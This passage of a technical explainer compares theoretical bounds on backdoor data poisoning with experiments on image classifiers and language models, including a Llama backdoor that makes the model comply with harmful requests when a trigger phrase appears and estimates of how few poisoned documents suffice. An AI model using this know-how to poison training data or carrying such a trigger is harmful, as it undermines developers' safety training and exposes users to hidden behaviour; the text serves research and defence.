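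Removal is useful only if it takes less work than training a new classifier. For some functions that depend on about log n of the n values, the method runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone. But if the labels have no structure, knowing the label at one point doesn't help predict the label at any other, and querying the suspect classifier is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labeled examples. These theorems apply to uniformly random strings, so they don't directly cover real e-mails and photographs, even though those have structure.

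## How the constructions compare with attacks carried out in experiments

According to Manoj and Blum's theorems, the number of mislabeled examples needed for a backdoor attack on an ERM learner does not depend on how much clean data the learner has. The same is largely true in experiments with neural networks. But networks learn backdoors from far fewer examples than the bounds require, and how many they need depends partly on details of training that ERM leaves out.

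### Early attacks on image classifiers

The BadNets attack of 2017 puts a small patch, such as a sticker, on an image and labels it as the target class. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also from 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues blend a fixed watermark into the whole image and also give the image the wrong label.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, tested both kinds of watermark and a slight warping of the whole image on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a widely used image network. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

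| Poison fraction | Patch | Blended pattern | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.9%, 100% | 93.9%, 99.8% | 93.6%, 94.8% |
| 10% | 93.7%, 100% | 93.8%, 100% | 93.4%, 99.7% |
| 50% | 93.2%, 100% | 93.1%, 100% | 92.8%, 99.9% |

A network trained on clean data reached 93.8% accuracy, so even a poison fraction of 50% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the second condition of Problem 2, that one classifier can fit the clean and poisoned data together. The trials don't show how few poisoned images are enough, because even the lowest fraction is about 500 images.

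Turner and colleagues found that the same simple approach usually failed when the labels were correct, which also fits the role of wrong labels in the proof.

None of the three watermarks strictly meets the conditions of Theorem 3, because every pixel of a color photograph varies. The Gaussian models are a better guide because they compare the watermark with the natural variation in its direction. They may also explain an experiment Manoj and Blum mention that used a single altered pixel as the watermark. A pixel's brightness varies a lot between photographs, but its contrast with its neighbors usually varies much less, so one odd pixel can stand out by many standard deviations.

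Warping changes each image differently instead of adding a fixed vector. Theorem 9 covers such a watermark if the class can memorize the warped images. The theorem doesn't show that warping will work on a particular network such as ResNet-18, because nobody has calculated that network's memorization capacity on photographs.

### How far the bounds are from the observed counts

Consider a linear classifier that sorts MNIST digits into two groups from their 784 pixel values. Its VC dimension is 785 if the boundary can lie anywhere. For a 90% success rate and a failure probability of 1%, Manoj and Blum's formula gives

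(785 + ln 100)/0.1 ≈ 7,900

poisoned images, before the unspecified constant and the missing logarithmic factor. The PAC bound with explicit constants gives about 159,000, which is more than twice the number of training images in MNIST. Yet Li and Liu's convolutional network learned a backdoor from 100 poisoned digits with a success rate of 79%, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that one sufficiently large poisoned example can be enough for linear models.

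The bound is so high partly because it is derived as if the learner got information about watermarked inputs only from the poisoned examples, when the clean examples already provide most of what it needs. Suppose there are enough clean examples to determine the weights in every direction the clean data span, and the watermark is perpendicular to all these directions. Then the only unknown is the amount c that the watermark adds to the score.

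Each watermarked input receives the target label once c passes a threshold that depends on the input's clean score. A classifier that fits all m poisoned examples must have a c above the highest of their thresholds. It can fail on more than 10% of new watermarked inputs only if all m thresholds fall within the lowest 90% of their distribution, which has probability 0.9^m. For m = 44, this is below 1%.

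Under these assumptions, 44 poisoned examples are enough, regardless of the number of pixels. In a real training set, the clean examples only partly determine the other weights, so the guarantee would need more than 44. But the calculation shows that the mechanism in the proof can work with tens of poisoned examples.

For deep networks, the general bound may give no useful guarantee. Manoj and Blum refer to experiments in which networks fit training sets with random labels. If a network can fit every possible labeling of its training inputs, its VC dimension is, by definition, at least the number of those inputs. The bound with explicit constants stays above 100% error until the number of poisoned examples reaches about 12 times the VC dimension. For a network that can fit every labeling of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that means at least 600,000 poisoned images.

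Such a bound gives a number of poisoned images that is enough for the attack to succeed, but fewer may also be enough. An attack that succeeds with 500 is therefore consistent with the bound, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, which would also be consistent with an attack that needed 100,000. A better test holds the number of poisoned images fixed and varies the amount of clean data.

### A fixed number of documents for language models

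Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

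The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain string of characters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the string and several hundred random tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random into the training text and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

They measured success by the increase in *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

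In the runs closest to Theorem 3, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the amount of clean text. They trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount, and the attack stayed about as effective.

They also resumed training Pythia, an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, from checkpoints roughly a quarter, half and almost all of the way through its original training. At the same learning rate, all three learned to switch from English to German after the watermark within four batches of poisoned text, so the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference.

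#### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a finished model receives further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the watermark. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted the formula

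success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m),

where n is the size of the training set and m is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas could fit the same data, so the slow growth is more trustworthy than its exact form.

The additional clean data were ordinary instructions. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the watermark, paired with a refusal, so the number of these refusals grew with the number of poisoned examples and not with the rest of the data. The experiment didn't test whether a large excess of refusals would make the backdoor harder to learn. Under Theorem 3, such an excess would make no difference, because only clean examples that carry the watermark can offset the poisoned ones.

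In a similar experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German when a question contained the watermark. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### Where the language models depart from the theorem

The theorem doesn't predict that the required poison count stays the same as the model grows. Its bound is proportional to the VC dimension, and a larger network of the same design can usually compute everything a smaller one can, so its VC dimension is at least as large. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text.

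The theorem also assumes that some classifier fits all the training data, which isn't true for the language models. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, and the poisoned documents deliberately include random tokens. One could treat the choice between sensible text and gibberish as a yes-or-no label, but the models weren't trained by minimizing errors on that label.

#### Training steps as well as examples

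Unlike ERM, gradient descent has to learn the backdoor in many small steps, and the experiments suggest that this largely determines how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

Similarly, Pythia needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The four batches that taught it to switch languages contained about 4,100 poisoned passages but provided only four training steps. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a minimum number of successive steps on poisoned data. If they are right, the constant count matches the theorem partly for a different reason: the number of steps needed to learn a simple rule doesn't depend much on how many other steps come between them.

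The order of the examples matters too. An ERM learner fits the whole training set at once, so extra clean data can't remove the backdoor while the poison remains in the set. A language model usually sees each example only once and can lose what it learned early. When Souly and colleagues put all of Llama's poisoned examples first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Further clean training also weakened Pythia's backdoor, though slowly.

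More targeted training worked faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor but didn't remove it entirely. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished assistant, which goes through much more training after learning from web text.

#### Which theory fits best

The results help distinguish between the theories. If the poison fraction had to stay constant, as in Seddik and Seddik's model, the largest language model would need more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. A string that never occurs in ordinary text is closer to a completely unused direction, for which the poison fraction doesn't matter.

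The backdoors were also more selective than the linear construction. If a linear classifier gives the same weight to each of three odd words, a message with two of them is pushed two thirds as far towards the target label. Souly and colleagues tested a Llama model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the watermark, a phrase of three invented Latin words, but behaved normally for 93% of those that contained a similar phrase. Theorem 3 allows for this precision in a richer class of classifiers, but gives no reason to expect it.

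### Are learned backdoors orthogonal to the main task?

In the linear construction, the watermark is perpendicular to the clean data. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar right angle in deep networks, but in the space of weights instead of inputs. They calculated the average gradient of the loss for a batch of clean images and a batch of watermarked ones. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If the two gradients are at 90° to each other, a small training step on one task has no effect on the other, to a first approximation.

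The table shows four of their results on CIFAR-10. The composite attack uses a combination of ordinary image features as its watermark.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Angle after 10 epochs | Angle after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 72° | 79° |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 61° | 73° |
| Warping | 99% | 62° | 65° |
| Composite | 94% | 40° | 43° |

Zhang and colleagues count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks. This standard is generous, because 70° has a cosine of 0.34, whereas two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always within one degree of a right angle. The clean and backdoor gradients are therefore far from independent, even for BadNets. The composite attack shows that a backdoor can work well even when these gradients are not close to orthogonal.

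#### Angles between gradients and angles between inputs

The linear attack shows that the two kinds of orthogonality differ. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input. A watermarked input x + η still contains x, so its gradient isn't perpendicular to the clean gradients even if η is perpendicular to the clean inputs.

In the four-point example, the watermark (0, 0, 0.5) is exactly perpendicular to the data. With the backdoored weights (1, 0, 8) and the logistic loss, the angle between the average clean and poisoned gradients is about 158°. It exceeds 90° because the poisoned examples have the wrong labels, so fitting them more closely pulls the first weight in the opposite direction from fitting the clean examples. With a watermark ten times as long and a third weight of 0.8, every score stays the same and the theorem applies in the same way,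 but the angle falls to about 110°.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to change the label of a watermarked image only if it came from one chosen class. The angles for the patch, blended pattern and warping were then between 47° and 53°, although the attacks still succeeded on 89–96% of images from that class. The patch's angle fell by nearly 30°, even though the watermark had not changed. The angle therefore depends on the rule the network has to learn, as well as on the watermark's direction in the input.

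#### Does the clean task leave the backdoor alone?

For Zhang and colleagues, orthogonality would explain why clean training doesn't erase a backdoor. They treat training as two stages, in which the model learns the backdoor first and the clean task second. BadNets fits this description well, since after 10 epochs its attack success rate was already 100%, while clean accuracy was only 71%.

For the second stage, they approximate the network's output f by a function that is linear in the weights. If θ_b are the weights after the first stage and θ_c those after the second, the output for a watermarked input x is

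f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

If the change in the weights is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. Similarly, in the linear attack, clean examples never change the weight on an unused direction.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The BadNets backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time. The language models' backdoors faded under clean training, so persistence seems to depend on the task and the training procedure. The approximation is less reliable when the second stage changes the weights a lot.

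If the angle measures how separate a backdoor is from the clean task, it should predict how easily a defense can remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report such a relationship across 14 attacks and 12 defenses, but with clear exceptions. One defense retrains the network to imitate the attention patterns of a cleaner copy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the warping attack (angle 65°) to about 1%, but two attacks with angles above 72° kept success rates of 96% and 100%.

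#### Linearity inside the network

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the part of a network that carries the backdoor behaves like a linear model. They selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the response to poisoned images, added small random changes to their inputs, and measured how well a linear function predicted the changes in their outputs. The score, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.99 for BadNets, 1.00 for the blended pattern and 0.68 for the composite attack.

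These scores lend some support to linear theories of backdoors, but how the neurons were selected favors a high score. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a strongly active neuron stays in its linear range when its input changes slightly, whether or not it belongs to a backdoor.

Other researchers look for the unused direction among a network's internal features. Based on the Gaussian models, a backdoor may be easier to learn when poisoned examples form their own cluster in those features, well apart from clean ones, but a separate cluster doesn't seem to be necessary. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a common view that poisoned examples form such a cluster, but Qi and colleagues built two attacks as counterexamples.

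### What the attacker has to know

The same linear approximation can help an attacker design better poisoned examples. If the output is linear in the weights, training with squared error has an exact solution that depends only on the labels and on inner products between the network's gradients at different inputs. The table of these inner products is the *neural tangent kernel*. An attacker can use it to estimate how changing a poisoned image would affect the trained network, without retraining it each time.

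In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2023) used this method to find poisoned examples by optimization. According to Peinemann and colleagues, the attack reached a 100% success rate in an experiment with one orthogonal backdoor task.

The kernel model shows why very few examples can be enough in the orthogonal case. Suppose the watermark adds the same vector v, perpendicular to all clean gradients, to the gradient of every input. The clean data fix the score of one spam message at −1, and the attacker adds a marked copy of it with the label +1. To fit this copy exactly, the learner must make the watermark add 2 to the score, which also moves every other message that scored −1 to +1 when it is marked.

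In a real network, the same watermark can change the gradient differently for each image, so the choice of poisoned images matters. The attacker can use the kernel to compare them, but this calculation requires the network's architecture and the training data, or a good substitute for them. Peinemann and colleagues write that earlier attacks generally needed either detailed knowledge of the data, with few poisoned examples, or many poisoned examples. Their own attack uses one poisoned example, and the attacker does not need individual training examples.

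Manoj and Blum's attacker knows the whole data distribution and the true labeler. The attackers in most of these experiments used much less information. To poison images with a patch or a blended pattern, an attacker only needs some images from outside the target class. Souly and colleagues built their gibberish documents from public text and random tokens, without calculating anything from the model or the rest of its training data. Unlike Manoj and Blum's threat model, Zhang and colleagues' lets the attacker control the training, but their basic patch and blended attacks don't use this control.

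To attack a language model in practice, an attacker mainly needs to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. That is more than a thousand times the poison fraction that worked on the largest model. But a document with hundreds of random tokens is easy to recognize, so a developer who filters out unreadable text might remove it before training.
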